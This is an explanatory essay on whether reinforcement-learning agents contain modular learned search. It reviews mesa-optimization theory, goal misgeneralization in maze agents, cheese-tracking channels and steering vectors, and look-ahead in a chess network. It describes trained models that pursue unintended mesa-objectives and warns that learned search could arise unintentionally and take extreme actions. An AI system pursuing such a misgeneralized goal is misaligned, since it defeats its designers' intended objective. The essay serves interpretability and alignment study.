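# Where Trained Agents Keep Their Goals and Plans, and Whether This Shows That Learned Search Is Modular

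## What it would mean for learned search to be modular

To search, a program generates several candidate plans or actions, evaluates them and chooses among them. Hand-written chess programs have done this for decades. Learned search is search that a neural network acquires through training, without a programmer writing it in. Training adjusts a network's many numerical parameters, and nobody knows in advance what method those parameters will implement. Researchers have therefore looked for goals, plans and search inside networks that play games and solve puzzles.

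If a network does search, the search is modular when it occupies a separable component. Such a component performs one function, does most of the network's work on that function, and can be studied or changed without disturbing the rest of the network. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses terms from neuroscience, calling a system functionally specialized if a given function consistently recruits only one sub-component, and modular if that specialization is very pronounced. Modularity is therefore a matter of degree, and the size of an effect matters as much as whether there is one.

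### How training by reward could produce search

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a network that chooses actions, by rewarding good outcomes. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, describe a standard version. At each step the network outputs a probability π(a) for every action a, and an estimate v of the reward still to come. Once the actual return g is known, training shifts the parameters θ in the direction

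$(g - v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$

which makes the chosen action more probable in similar situations if it turned out better than the estimate, and less probable if it turned out worse. Nothing in this rule mentions plans. The agent has no explicit model of its environment to run forward either, which is why the method has the name "model-free". But the rule adjusts every parameter that had a part in the choice, and some of those may compute what the board will look like a few moves on. If that computation leads to better choices, training strengthens it like any other useful computation.

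Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the general possibility a name. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through parameter settings; they call it the base optimizer. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is an optimizer as well. ("Mesa" is their opposite of "meta": the model sits one level below the process that made it.)

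Why would training ever settle on such a model? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy calculation. Suppose training can spend P bits of optimization in all, on an environment with N different instances, each of which needs its own policy. Let x be the bits of search that the trained model does for itself on each instance, and f(x) what it costs training to build a model capable of that. Training spreads the remainder over all the instances, so each one gets

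$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$

and the best x is the one that makes this largest. One more bit of search at run time pays for itself as long as building it costs fewer than N bits. With a single maze it rarely would. With a million mazes it nearly always would. The assumption that every instance needs a completely distinct policy is unrealistic, and they say themselves that the model makes many questionable simplifications. They add two considerations that do not depend on it. A short general path-finding routine can be a more compact solution than a long list of turns, and training tends to favour compact solutions. Networks with memory can also store intermediate results, which gives a search more room to run.

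There are also reasons to doubt it. Training improves a network in small steps, and part of a search algorithm may be no more useful than none, so training might never produce a complete one. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points to a limit in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Information passes through a fixed number of layers, each with its own parameters. If the search needs a subroutine five times, the network must learn five separate copies of it.

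Hubinger and colleagues cared about learned search because of what its objective might be. Programmers choose the reward, which is the base objective, but not the mesa-objective, which the trained model uses in its search. The mesa-objective only has to agree with the reward on the training data. Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and both objectives fit every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may competently navigate to the wrong thing. They also worried that search could arise where no one intended it and take extreme actions in pursuit of its objective. The concern extends beyond agents, since a model trained only to predict the next word could also become a mesa-optimizer, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes.

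A policy made entirely of heuristics could also run to red objects, so pursuing a wrong goal doesn't prove that an agent searches. Good performance doesn't prove it either. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, which is why it makes sense to look inside the network. They also warn that "mesa-optimizer" does not mean a subsystem or a subagent within the network, and a network could search with all of its parts at once.

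### Three ways to choose a move in one maze

Suppose a mouse is at a junction, with cheese four squares due north. The north corridor ends at a wall after two squares. The east corridor reaches the cheese in eight steps, and the west corridor reaches it in ten.

A network could choose using a table of heuristics, which are rules that map patterns in the current maze to actions. The rule "Go towards the cheese if the way is open" wrongly sends the mouse north. A larger table with entries for short dead ends and for which side to prefer correctly sends the mouse east, but the network still never works out where the mouse will be later.

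Look-ahead means computing future moves or states and using them to choose the present action. The network represents that after this step east comes another, then four steps north and two west, and it picks east now partly because of this continuation. It considers only this one sequence, which comes from a learned heuristic, so if a wall blocked the last square, the network would have no alternative to compare it with.

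A network that searches might evaluate three routes, find that north is a dead end, east has a cost of eight and west has a cost of ten, and take the east route because its cost is lowest. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) likewise distinguish look-ahead along a single line of play from the comparison of several lines, "what one might call *search*".

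All three networks step east. Testing them on other mazes would help distinguish them, but only partly, because a large enough lookup table can cover a great many mazes.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. A mouse meets those conditions if it plans to take the west route, predicts that it will be too long, and replaces it with the east route. It has also searched, though it never held both routes in mind at once. Search can also work on things other than routes. NicholasKees and janus point out that people often search over constraints instead. A network might start at the cheese, find that it can be reached only from the east or west, and so rule out the north corridor without tracing it. An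 experimenter looking for complete routes would miss this kind of search.

We also need to distinguish the goal representation, the plan and the process that produces the plan inside the network. The goal representation consists of activations that encode what or where the agent is heading for and that affect its behaviour. The plan is a record of moves to come. The heuristic mouse has a goal representation, because it needs to register where the cheese is, but it has no plan. A stored route may be the product of a search, but a memorized route would look the same once stored.

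### Channels, attention heads and the residual stream

As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The architecture determines how these are arranged, and therefore what "a location in the network" can mean.

Convolutional networks are common in agents that see a grid or an image. Each layer holds a stack of grids called channels, with one value per location. The layer computes each value by applying a small filter to the area around that location in the layer below, and it uses the same filter at every location. A channel can therefore work like a map of the maze, with high values wherever some feature is present. In the agent that Bush and colleagues studied, the grids in the recurrent layers have the same dimensions as the game board, so researchers can examine what the network represents at a particular square.

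A transformer has a list of positions. In a language model each position is a piece of text; in the chess network of Jenner and colleagues each is one of the 64 squares. Every position carries a running vector, the residual stream, which all layers read and update. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update for layer ℓ as

$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$

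where the MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Since each layer only adds, the stream at any depth is the original input plus everything written so far, and researchers can pull the sum apart into contributions.

Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. For every pair of positions, a head computes an attention entry, a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much information the receiving position takes from the sending one. A head in the chess network has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, and an experimenter can remove a single entry or the whole head.

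Channels and heads are parts of a network's architecture, and the functions it learns need not divide along the same lines. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) tested how structure relates to function by building networks out of sub-networks and varying how sparsely the sub-networks connected to each other. Sparser connections increased specialization, but the sub-networks became highly specialized only when they were almost completely separated. Channels and heads are convenient to examine, but finding a function in one of them is little evidence that the network divides its work that way.

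### Four tools and what each can establish

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a network's activations, such as whether the mouse will enter a particular square. It can find only the facts researchers think to test for. Probes are usually linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and pick the answer with the highest sum. A successful probe shows that the information is there in an accessible form. But the probe may be detecting something merely correlated with the fact, or computing the fact itself, so careful experimenters train comparison probes, as Bush and colleagues did on the raw board and Jenner and colleagues did on a network with random parameters. Even a clean result doesn't show that the network uses the information. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) argues, researchers have to intervene on the network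 to show that.

Ablation removes a part's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, to see what changes. If the mouse then makes mistakes, the part was doing something that mattered, but it is hard to say what. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zeroing a part destroys all the information it carries, relevant or not. They also note that zero has no special meaning to the network, so the damage may come partly from giving later layers unusual input. If the mouse's behavior doesn't change, another part may have taken over the ablated part's role.

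Activation patching is more selective. Suppose a wall closes the east corridor in a copy of the maze above, so that west is now correct. We can run the network on the open maze but overwrite one channel with the values it had on the closed one. Everything the mazes share stays fixed, so if the mouse turns west, that channel carries information about the difference between them. Copying closed-maze values into the open-maze run tests whether the original values were necessary for the behaviour, while copying open-maze values into the closed-maze run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. When parts are patched one at a time, the sufficiency test misses both A and B if the choice depends on the two together, and the necessity test misses both if either is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that a result holds only for the kind of inputs tested.

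Experimenters often report the effect as a fall in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct move. A fall in p from 90% to 50% lowers the log odds by about 2.2, and so does a fall from 50% to 10%. The measure is useful because the same change inside a network can shift p a lot or hardly at all, depending on where p started.

Steering changes activations or weights at run time to alter behaviour without retraining. For example, writing a false cheese position into the right channel may send the mouse there. Success shows that the change is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the network normally produces it by that path, a point He and colleagues make about swapped representations generally. Barez and colleagues give an example from language models, where a direction in the residual stream that turns refusals on and off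 need not be the only way, or the whole way, in which the model represents refusal. Steering can also be fragile. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), its effects depend heavily on the layer, the strength of the change, the inputs and the architecture.

### Five claims inside "search is modular"

NicholasKees and janus give the best reason to expect modular search. An algorithm that can search for many different things has to take its target as an input, which suggests that separate machinery supplies it. They also expect training to favour modules, because changing a sprawling mechanism breaks more than changing a contained one.

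*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay written partly in reply, describes a much messier alternative, in which a stack of heuristics spread through the network borrows bits of search procedures. It compares this to a grandmaster who has one second to move and relies on habits shaped by years of slower calculation. The essay predicts that maze-solving and chess-playing networks will not solve their problems by applying one procedure over and over. This argument relies on most networks running each layer only once, and the essay acknowledges that it would need to be reconsidered for networks with more recurrence, which reuse the same layers.

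"Modular" covers several claims in this dispute, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for another. They ask progressively more of a network:

1. Goal information has a location. A small, named part of the network carries what or where the agent is heading for, and changing that part changes where the agent goes. A probe result alone would not be enough.
2. Plan information has a location. Researchers can read future moves from a small part before the agent makes them, and altering what is stored there alters the moves to match.
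3. The process that builds the plan has a location. This requires finding the parts that propose, evaluate and revise candidates, and showing that without them plans stop forming or stop improving. A stored plan, however easy to read, does not meet this test.
4. That location does little else and is responsible for most of the behaviour. Removing it should ruin the mouse's route-finding and leave, say, its avoidance of walls alone. He and colleagues describe a stronger form of this test, the double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs function X but not Y, and damage to part B impairs Y but not X.
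5. The objective can change while the search stays intact. After someone replaces the goal inside the network, the agent should reach the new target about as reliably as it reaches a real one in the same place.

Localization means finding that a small, named part carries a given piece of information or has an outsized effect. Such a finding can support the first two claims but may provide no evidence about the other three. It can mislead even when used only to choose where to intervene, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found for facts stored in language models.

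The fifth claim matters most in practice, because proposals to make an agent safe by redirecting its search depend on it. It can hold without the fourth, since a search could run through the entire network and still take its target from one small, replaceable input. An agent can also pass the test for the fifth claim without searching. A mouse that simply heads towards the cheese will also head towards a false cheese position, so the test is only informative in mazes where heading straight for the target fails.

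## Maze-solving agents: channels that track the goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. They found eleven channels that track the cheese's position, and they could often send the mouse somewhere else by changing a single activation in one of them. This is an early result. The team picked out the channels by eye and used simple tools, and later work on similar networks has complicated their findings. It is still a useful place to begin because the mazes are easy to picture and nobody had built a place for a goal into the network.

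### A mouse with two destinations

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained fifteen maze-solving networks to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Network n was trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right n×n squares of the maze. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It takes a 64×64-pixel colour image of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of four moves and for standing still. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and reaching the cheese earns a reward and ends the episode.

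The network has no memory, so at every step it computes its move from the current picture alone, in one pass through its layers. The mazes contain no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares, and the mouse can only recover from a wrong turn by going back.

After training, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. In some mazes the mouse went to the cheese, in others it ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner, where the cheese had been during training, and in a few it went to neither. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the same tendency to go to the corner in a network from this family. In a maze with no cheese, the network gave "up" a probability above 80%. In another maze, where the route to the corner began with a step to the left, it chose left with 96% probability, so it had learned more than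 a habit of going up. These results come from single mazes, but they are consistent with the larger sample that Mini and colleagues collected.

That sample came from 10,000 random mazes. The team kept the 5,239 in which the mouse reaches a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner part ways, and in which the cheese lies outside its old 5×5 region. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the mouse would get the cheese, using three distances:

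- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The regression was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". A larger value for any of the three distances lowered the predicted chance that the mouse would get the cheese. The first distance mattered most. Accuracy fell to 75.9% without it, but stayed close to 82% when either of the others was removed. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) illustrate the effect with two mazes in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the blog post from which the paper grew. In one, the mouse takes a four-square detour to get cheese near the corner. In the other, the cheese is only two squares off the mouse's path but far from the corner, and the mouse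 walks past it.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that which one prevails depends on context. They emphasize the third distance because a mouse that only pursued a quick reward would be affected by the number of steps to the cheese, not by a straight line through walls. An effect of straight-line distance therefore suggests that cheese attracts the mouse by being visually close. The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the rest, since Turner, Grietzer and colleagues reported in reply to a reader that the variable did not help in some regressions on a second batch of mazes. The effect of steps is firmer because the team also tested it by editing mazes. When they lengthened the route to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became far less likely to go for it, so something in the network responds to the walls between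 the mouse and the cheese.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The team looked for channels that track the cheese about halfway through the network, in a layer with 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Grietzer looked through the channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. Ten other channels behaved similarly. Trim and Grayston looked at earlier layers and found channels for walls, paths and corners, but none that activated only at the cheese, though they note that the coarse resolution there could have hidden one.

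To see whether channel 55 influences the mouse, Grietzer zeroed it in dozens of mazes. According to Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, this "reliably but subtly" weakened cheese-seeking and had no other visible effect. Channel 55 therefore seems to contribute only to cheese-seeking, but the effect of removing it was so small that other parts of the network must contribute too.

Mini and colleagues' main test was resampling, which meant overwriting the eleven channels with their values from another maze. If the channels pass on only the position of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should behave as though its own cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they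 matched.

The gap is large enough to show that the channels influence the mouse through the position of the cheese. It is harder to judge how complete this influence is, because in many mazes the mouse heads for the corner wherever the cheese is. The 40% would therefore fall well short of 100% even if these channels carried all the network's information about the cheese. The 11% shows that they also carry something besides its position, as the team acknowledges.

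In a second version of the test, the team resampled the goal-tracking channels in 30 mazes and measured the average change in action probabilities over all open squares. As a control, they did the same with eleven channels chosen at random from the rest.

| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
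| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels are sensitive to where the cheese is, as the hypothesis predicts. But most of the disturbance they cause appears even when the cheese stays put, and this is larger than anything the random channels cause. Mini and colleagues say these results are weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suggest they may have picked channels that are unusually influential in general, and note that the average hides whether a change consists of many tiny shifts or a few big ones. The averaging probably explains much of the difference from the 40% result, since the mouse has only one sensible way to go from most squares and the cheese's position can matter at only a few.

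### Moving the mouse with one activation

If later layers use the positive patch in channel 55 to locate the cheese, a false patch should attract the mouse. The team set one activation in the channel to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on a single maze, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The channel's negative values seem to matter little, since the false patch worked about as well when the team replaced all of them with a uniform value.

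To measure how well this works across a whole maze, Mini and colleagues use what they call the normalized path probability. Take the shortest path from the start to a target square, with t steps, and let π(aᵢ | sᵢ) be the probability that the network gives to the correct move at the i-th square. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$

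Suppose the target is four steps away and the correct moves have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. The chance of making all four is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.324. The path's score is the fourth root of this, about 0.75. Taking the root makes near and distant targets comparable. A path of 40 steps with a probability of 0.75 at each would get the same score, although the chance of making all 40 correct moves is about one in 100,000.

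For each target square in a maze, the team removed the cheese, made the edit for that square and computed the score. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels with a smaller value of +1.0 in each. Over a 20-step path, a score of 0.647 means about a one in 6,000 chance of completing the path without error, and 0.695 means about one in 1,450. These scores are not success rates, and they count every pause and corrected mistake as a failure, even though the mouse can still reach the target after either. Comparing the two scores is more useful than considering either alone, and it suggests that editing the ten extra channels helps only a little.

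Moving the real cheese to the target square worked better than any edit. Real cheese changes the picture, so it affects every channel that depends on the cheese, including any that nobody has identified, while the edits reach only channels among the eleven on the list. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms. That is likely, and the subtle effect of zeroing channel 55 also supports it. But part of the gap may arise because a single hand-made spike is a crude copy of the pattern that real cheese produces, and the later layers may respond to it less strongly even if the list is complete.

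The edits also worked much better in some places than in others. The mouse has a default route from the bottom-left corner to the top right, and targets further from that route had lower scores. The edited network still scored higher than the unedited one at every distance. A member of the team, replying to a reader, guessed from experience that in the largest mazes, editing about eleven activations would bring the mouse to the top-left corner half the time and to the bottom-right corner about 14% of the time. The team had not measured these rates.

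The mouse can reach a target close to its default route by following that route and turning off once, near the end. A target deep in another part of the maze requires several correct choices that the mouse would not otherwise make. The edit is least reliable for these targets, which would be the most informative test of path-finding. Replacing the goal inside this network therefore has a weaker effect than moving the actual goal.

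### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team had a second way of steering, which came first historically and led them to channel 55. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the starting square both times, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The result is the cheese vector. It covers all 32,768 activations at the halfway point. Write A(m, c, x) for those activations when the maze is m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is at x, and let x₀ be the starting square. The edited activations are then

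$A'(m,c,x) = A(m,c,x) + \alpha\,[A(m,c,x_0) - A(m,\varnothing,x_0)]$

where ∅ stands for no cheese. With α = −1 and the mouse at the starting square, everything cancels except A(m, ∅, x₀), and the network computes exactly what it would if the cheese were gone. As soon as the mouse moves, the terms no longer cancel, and there is no guarantee that a vector from the starting square will do anything sensible. In practice it does. Over 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector greatly reduced the probability of heading for the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent instead.

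Adding the vector did almost nothing. Grietzer suggested that subtraction may remove the signal for cheese from one part of the image, while addition only signals cheese where the network has already detected some. If so, a vector from one maze should work in any other maze with cheese in the same place. It did, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The explanation is incomplete, because in a few mazes the mouse behaved differently when the vector was subtracted than when the cheese was removed.

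In *Maze-solving agents* (2023), Turner built a similar vector for the corner. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is drawn more strongly to the corner when the open squares reach the extreme top right, which they do not in every maze. Turner therefore edited a maze so that its reachable top-right square was higher up, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding this top-right vector drew the mouse towards the corner, often in other mazes too. Unlike with the cheese vector, subtracting it had little effect. Applying both vectors together could make the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

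Turner wrote that he did not know why the effects were so lopsided. A reader suggested that the top-right vector changes what the network perceives but not its values, so that the mouse acts as though a path ran all the way to the corner. Together with Grietzer's idea about the cheese, this would explain both cases. On this account, an edit works when it contradicts what the network perceives, by deleting cheese that is there or inserting a path that is not, and does little when it repeats what the network already perceives. Turner found at least one exception, a maze in which adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in the network trained with n = 6. Mini and colleagues favour another explanation for the corner, in which the network tracks a priority for going there and the vector raises it.

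The vectors are weaker evidence about location than the channels are. Each vector changes every activation in a layer, so its success shows that the layer contains usable information about the cheese or the corner, but not which part of the layer contains it. Turner also explains that the team chose this layer by trying the cheese vector at every available layer and keeping the one that looked interesting. However, subtracting the cheese vector also worked in all the other maze-solvers that ever go out of their way for cheese, though the result was ambiguous in the one with n = 2.

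### A marker for the cheese, or a motive to seek it?

Turner, Grietzer and colleagues described the circuits fed by channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A reader objected that the channel might encode only a belief about where the cheese is. Changing an agent's belief about where to find something it wants will send it to the wrong place without changing what it wants.

The team gave two replies. The first was that motivation must eventually reduce to simple operations that do not look like motivation, and that a part of the network that attracts the mouse to wherever the cheese is deserves to be called motivation. The second was that the channels differ. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 works only in certain parts of the maze, and each channel seems to start a computation that encourages cheese-seeking under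 slightly different conditions.

The eleven channels are more accurately described as a record of one possible destination, the cheese, than as a representation of the mouse's goal. Channel 55 still marks the cheese in mazes where the mouse is heading for the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues overwrote the channels with values from a maze where the cheese was far from that corner, the mouse ignored the new position, just as it ignores real cheese there. The channels supplied a location, but the rest of the network determined whether the mouse went there. For the other destination, the corner, the team found a vector but no channels.

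Whether an edit changes the mouse's beliefs or its values makes little difference for steering it, since either kind of edit moves it. The distinction would matter for a more capable agent. The reader argued that an agent with complicated plans might respond unpredictably to a false belief, whereas a change to its values would carry over to whatever it planned. The team replied that retargeting the search of a very capable system was probably not practical, and that they were more interested in how training forms such circuits.

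Mini and colleagues describe the goal representations in this network as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". "Retargetable" is fair if one adds "partly", as they do elsewhere. "Distributed" is well supported, since editing eleven channels works only slightly better than editing one, and real cheese attracts the agent more strongly than either edit. "Redundant" is true in that many channels mark the same spot, but the contrast between channels 42 and 55 suggests that they are not interchangeable. Representations with these properties are unlike a separable component, because no single part could be removed to stop the network from seeking cheese.

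### Where does the route come from?

The eleven channels mark the mouse's destination but do not contain a route to it. The resampling test supports this. When values from a maze with entirely different walls replaced the originals, the mouse's preferred action usually stayed the same, though a route stored for one maze would have been wrong in the other. By contrast, the channels that *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes in a network for the puzzle game Sokoban mark the squares where the agent is going to move up, down, left or right.

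Mini and colleagues did not look for the process that converts a spot into a sequence of turns, so their study leaves open whether the network computes paths at all. Some behaviour suggests that it does so at least in part. Retargeted mice go round walls, and lengthening the route to the cheese makes the mouse less inclined to fetch it. But the mazes have no loops, so the network never has to compare two routes to the same square. It only has to recognize which branch leads towards the target, and it can do so again at every step. The network also has few layers in which to trace a long corridor from end to end, because each convolutional layer passes information only between nearby squares.

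A reader of the blog post proposed a way to find the layer where path-finding begins. Subtracting the cheese from the input image hides it, and the same subtraction should keep working in later layers as long as the network is only decoding the image. Planning would start at the layer where the subtraction stops working. This test assumes that the network finishes decoding the image before it starts planning, which isn't guaranteed.

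Another researcher used the team's tools to work backward from the same network's output, building pairs of mazes that differed in a single wall, so that the way to the cheese led up in one and right in the other, and looking for activations that changed. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121's activations summed to 36.7 when the correct move was up and 1.9 when it was right. The same pattern held in random mazes. Other channels in the layer corresponded to other directions, including channel 73 for right.

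These direction channels help explain misgeneralization. When the cheese was in its old region, a high total in channel 73 at a decision square coincided with the cheese lying to the right, and the mouse went right 98% of the time. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right 98% of the time when the total was high, but the cheese lay that way in only 33% of mazes. In the rest, the corner lay to the right. The last layers therefore responded to the channel as before, and the error arose before the channel became active. Zeroing channel 121 confirmed that such channels affect behaviour. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful, the mouse found the cheese 52% of the time with the channel zeroed and 40% with it intact.

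A direction channel is even less like a plan than a cheese-tracking channel is, because its high values appear only around the mouse and indicate only the next step. Halfway through the network, some channels encode the cheese's location and almost nothing about the walls. At the last convolutional layer, some channels encode the right way to turn. The network must therefore combine the cheese's location with the maze layout largely between those two points, or in the other 117 channels at the halfway point. Neither project traced how it does this. Zeroing the 16 most important direction channels together changed a great deal, but in the maze where the researcher tried it, the mouse would still have reached the cheese. This suggests that the information about direction is also spread over many channels.

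Langosco and colleagues found that their agent's action probabilities and its estimate of future reward reflected different proxy goals. This suggests that the agent did not choose its route using its reward estimate, because we would then expect both to reflect the same goal.

### An agent with several targets

The maze mouse had one kind of object to find. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* (2026), by a master's student at the University of Cape Town, studies an agent with several. In the game Heist, the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order, blue, green and red, to open locks on the way to a gem. The student trained a network with five convolutional layers, smaller than the maze-solver's, until it mastered the game. The agent was then tested in a maze with four arms, an object in each arm and no locks. It could have gone straight to the gem, but it still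 took the blue key first about 93% of the time.

The student looked for an equivalent of the cheese channels by placing each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor and recording the average activation of every channel as the agent approached. The activation of the same channels followed almost the same course each time, at a higher or lower level depending on the object, whereas a network with a channel for each object should have activated different ones. In two of the later convolutional layers, the correlations between these courses averaged 0.956 and 0.931. The first layer does have specialized channels, and a probe on a single one could often detect one kind of object with over 90% accuracy. Once the network combines their signals, these no longer exist as separate channels.

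This suggested a crude form of steering, in which the student added the same constant to every activation in a layer. At +4.8 in the last convolutional layer, the agent went for the green key 94% of the time, and at −5.8 it took the red key 52% of the time, while still mostly finding its way. These values were not predictable, though. In an earlier layer, +0.3 was enough to make the agent choose the red key 75% of the time. The post also reports that steering with vectors, as Mini and colleagues had done, gave much poorer control here.

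These shifts arise from a map of the maze. Within a channel, activations were strongly negative in regions the agent had not yet visited, and they rose to nearly zero around an object when the agent collected it. One channel's average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. The student calls this spatial gating and tested it by holding the activations at zero in three arms of the four-armed maze. The agent went into the fourth arm every time, although the other three were still open. Holding 13 of the layer's 32 channels at zero was enough to keep the agent out of a chosen arm, whatever object was there.

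The post describes the negative values both as marking regions of interest and as suppressing future objectives. The zeroing experiment supports the first description over the second. If negative values suppressed an objective, setting them to zero should have drawn the agent towards it, but it kept the agent away. This experiment is also stronger evidence than the constants are, because zero is within the normal range of these activations and no one had to search for a value that worked. However, it involves only one choice between four short arms, so it shows that the map affects which way the agent goes, but not how the agent finds its way through a complicated maze.

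The student looked for a division between choosing a target and working out how to reach it. Probes could read the current target from the middle convolutional layers with up to 99.3% accuracy, which fell to 76.8% in the second of the three fully connected layers near the output. Accuracy for the direction of the next move peaked in that same layer, at 67.3%. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes this as two stages, first identifying the goal and then planning how to get there. The evidence for the first stage is convincing, but the case for a separate planning stage rests on a small difference, because direction was already readable at 63.6% in an earlier convolutional layer. In the final layer, the direction probe did no better than chance. That layer produces the action, so it must contain the information in some form that the probe missed.

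The task and the network had both changed since 2023, and the student trained on an unlimited supply of mazes, so it is hard to say which difference removed the dedicated channels. The obvious candidate is having several targets. A network with one thing to find can dedicate channels to it, but when the target changes during an episode, a shared map of places still worth visiting may be more efficient.

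## Chess: one attention head that carries a future move

The maze-solving agents represented the cheese's location, but nobody found a stored route inside them. Jenner and colleagues found something closer to a plan in a chess network. In difficult puzzles, the network stores information at the square where its following move will land, and it needs this information to choose its present move. One attention head often passes the information to the square of the present move. Later studies of look-ahead in the same network build on this result.

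### A chess engine without its tree search

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that uses the network to guide its exploration of future positions. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the tree search. The network takes in one board position and, in a single pass through its layers, gives a probability to every legal move. It still plays well this way. A bot that runs a slightly smaller Leela network without search is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

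The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads in each layer, 109 million parameters and one position for each of the 64 squares. After the last layer, it scores each move using only the vectors at the move's source square, where the piece starts, and its target square, where the piece lands. The team therefore guessed that if the network computes future moves, it might store them on their source or target squares too, though the information could have been anywhere.

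The network runs no tree search when it chooses a move on its own, but it learned to predict the results of tree searches that an earlier model ran to generate the training data. It could have done so by learning to search, by learning which moves tend to be good in which kinds of position, or by some mixture of the two.

### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

Even human players can choose many moves without calculating, so the team wanted positions where rules of thumb were likely to fail. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and the best line of play for both sides. The first move in this line is the one the player must find, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move.

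In the team's main example, White moves a knight to g6, where it checks the black king in the corner. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the h-pawn. That opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The first and second moves both land on g6, and the third lands on h4. A player who counts only material would reject the first move because it gives away a knight. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that the network gives the knight move a probability of 70.7%.

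To pick out difficult puzzles, the team used a second chess network with only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the set if it passed three tests:

| Network | Moves | Probability required |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | Each of the player's moves | At most 10% |
| Leela | Each of the player's moves | At least 50% |
| Small network | The opponent's reply | At least 50% |

About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. Each test affects what the experiments can show.

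Keeping only the puzzles that the small network fails to solve removes those that simple pattern matching can solve. In the remaining positions, Leela does something that the small network cannot. This doesn't prove that the extra ability is look-ahead, because Leela is about 280 times as large and has room for many more patterns, including ones too rare or too complicated for the small network to learn.

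The team kept only puzzles that Leela solves because they needed to know which future moves to look for. A solved puzzle has one correct continuation to look for, but when Leela fails, it might be considering any of many wrong ones. The results therefore cover only cases where the network succeeds and cannot show how often it looks ahead in general.

The test on the opponent's reply has a similar purpose. If Black had two good replies, White's third move would depend on Black's choice, so there would be no single move to find. But the test also removes many of the positions where comparing different lines would be most useful, so the puzzles suit a study of look-ahead better than a study of search.

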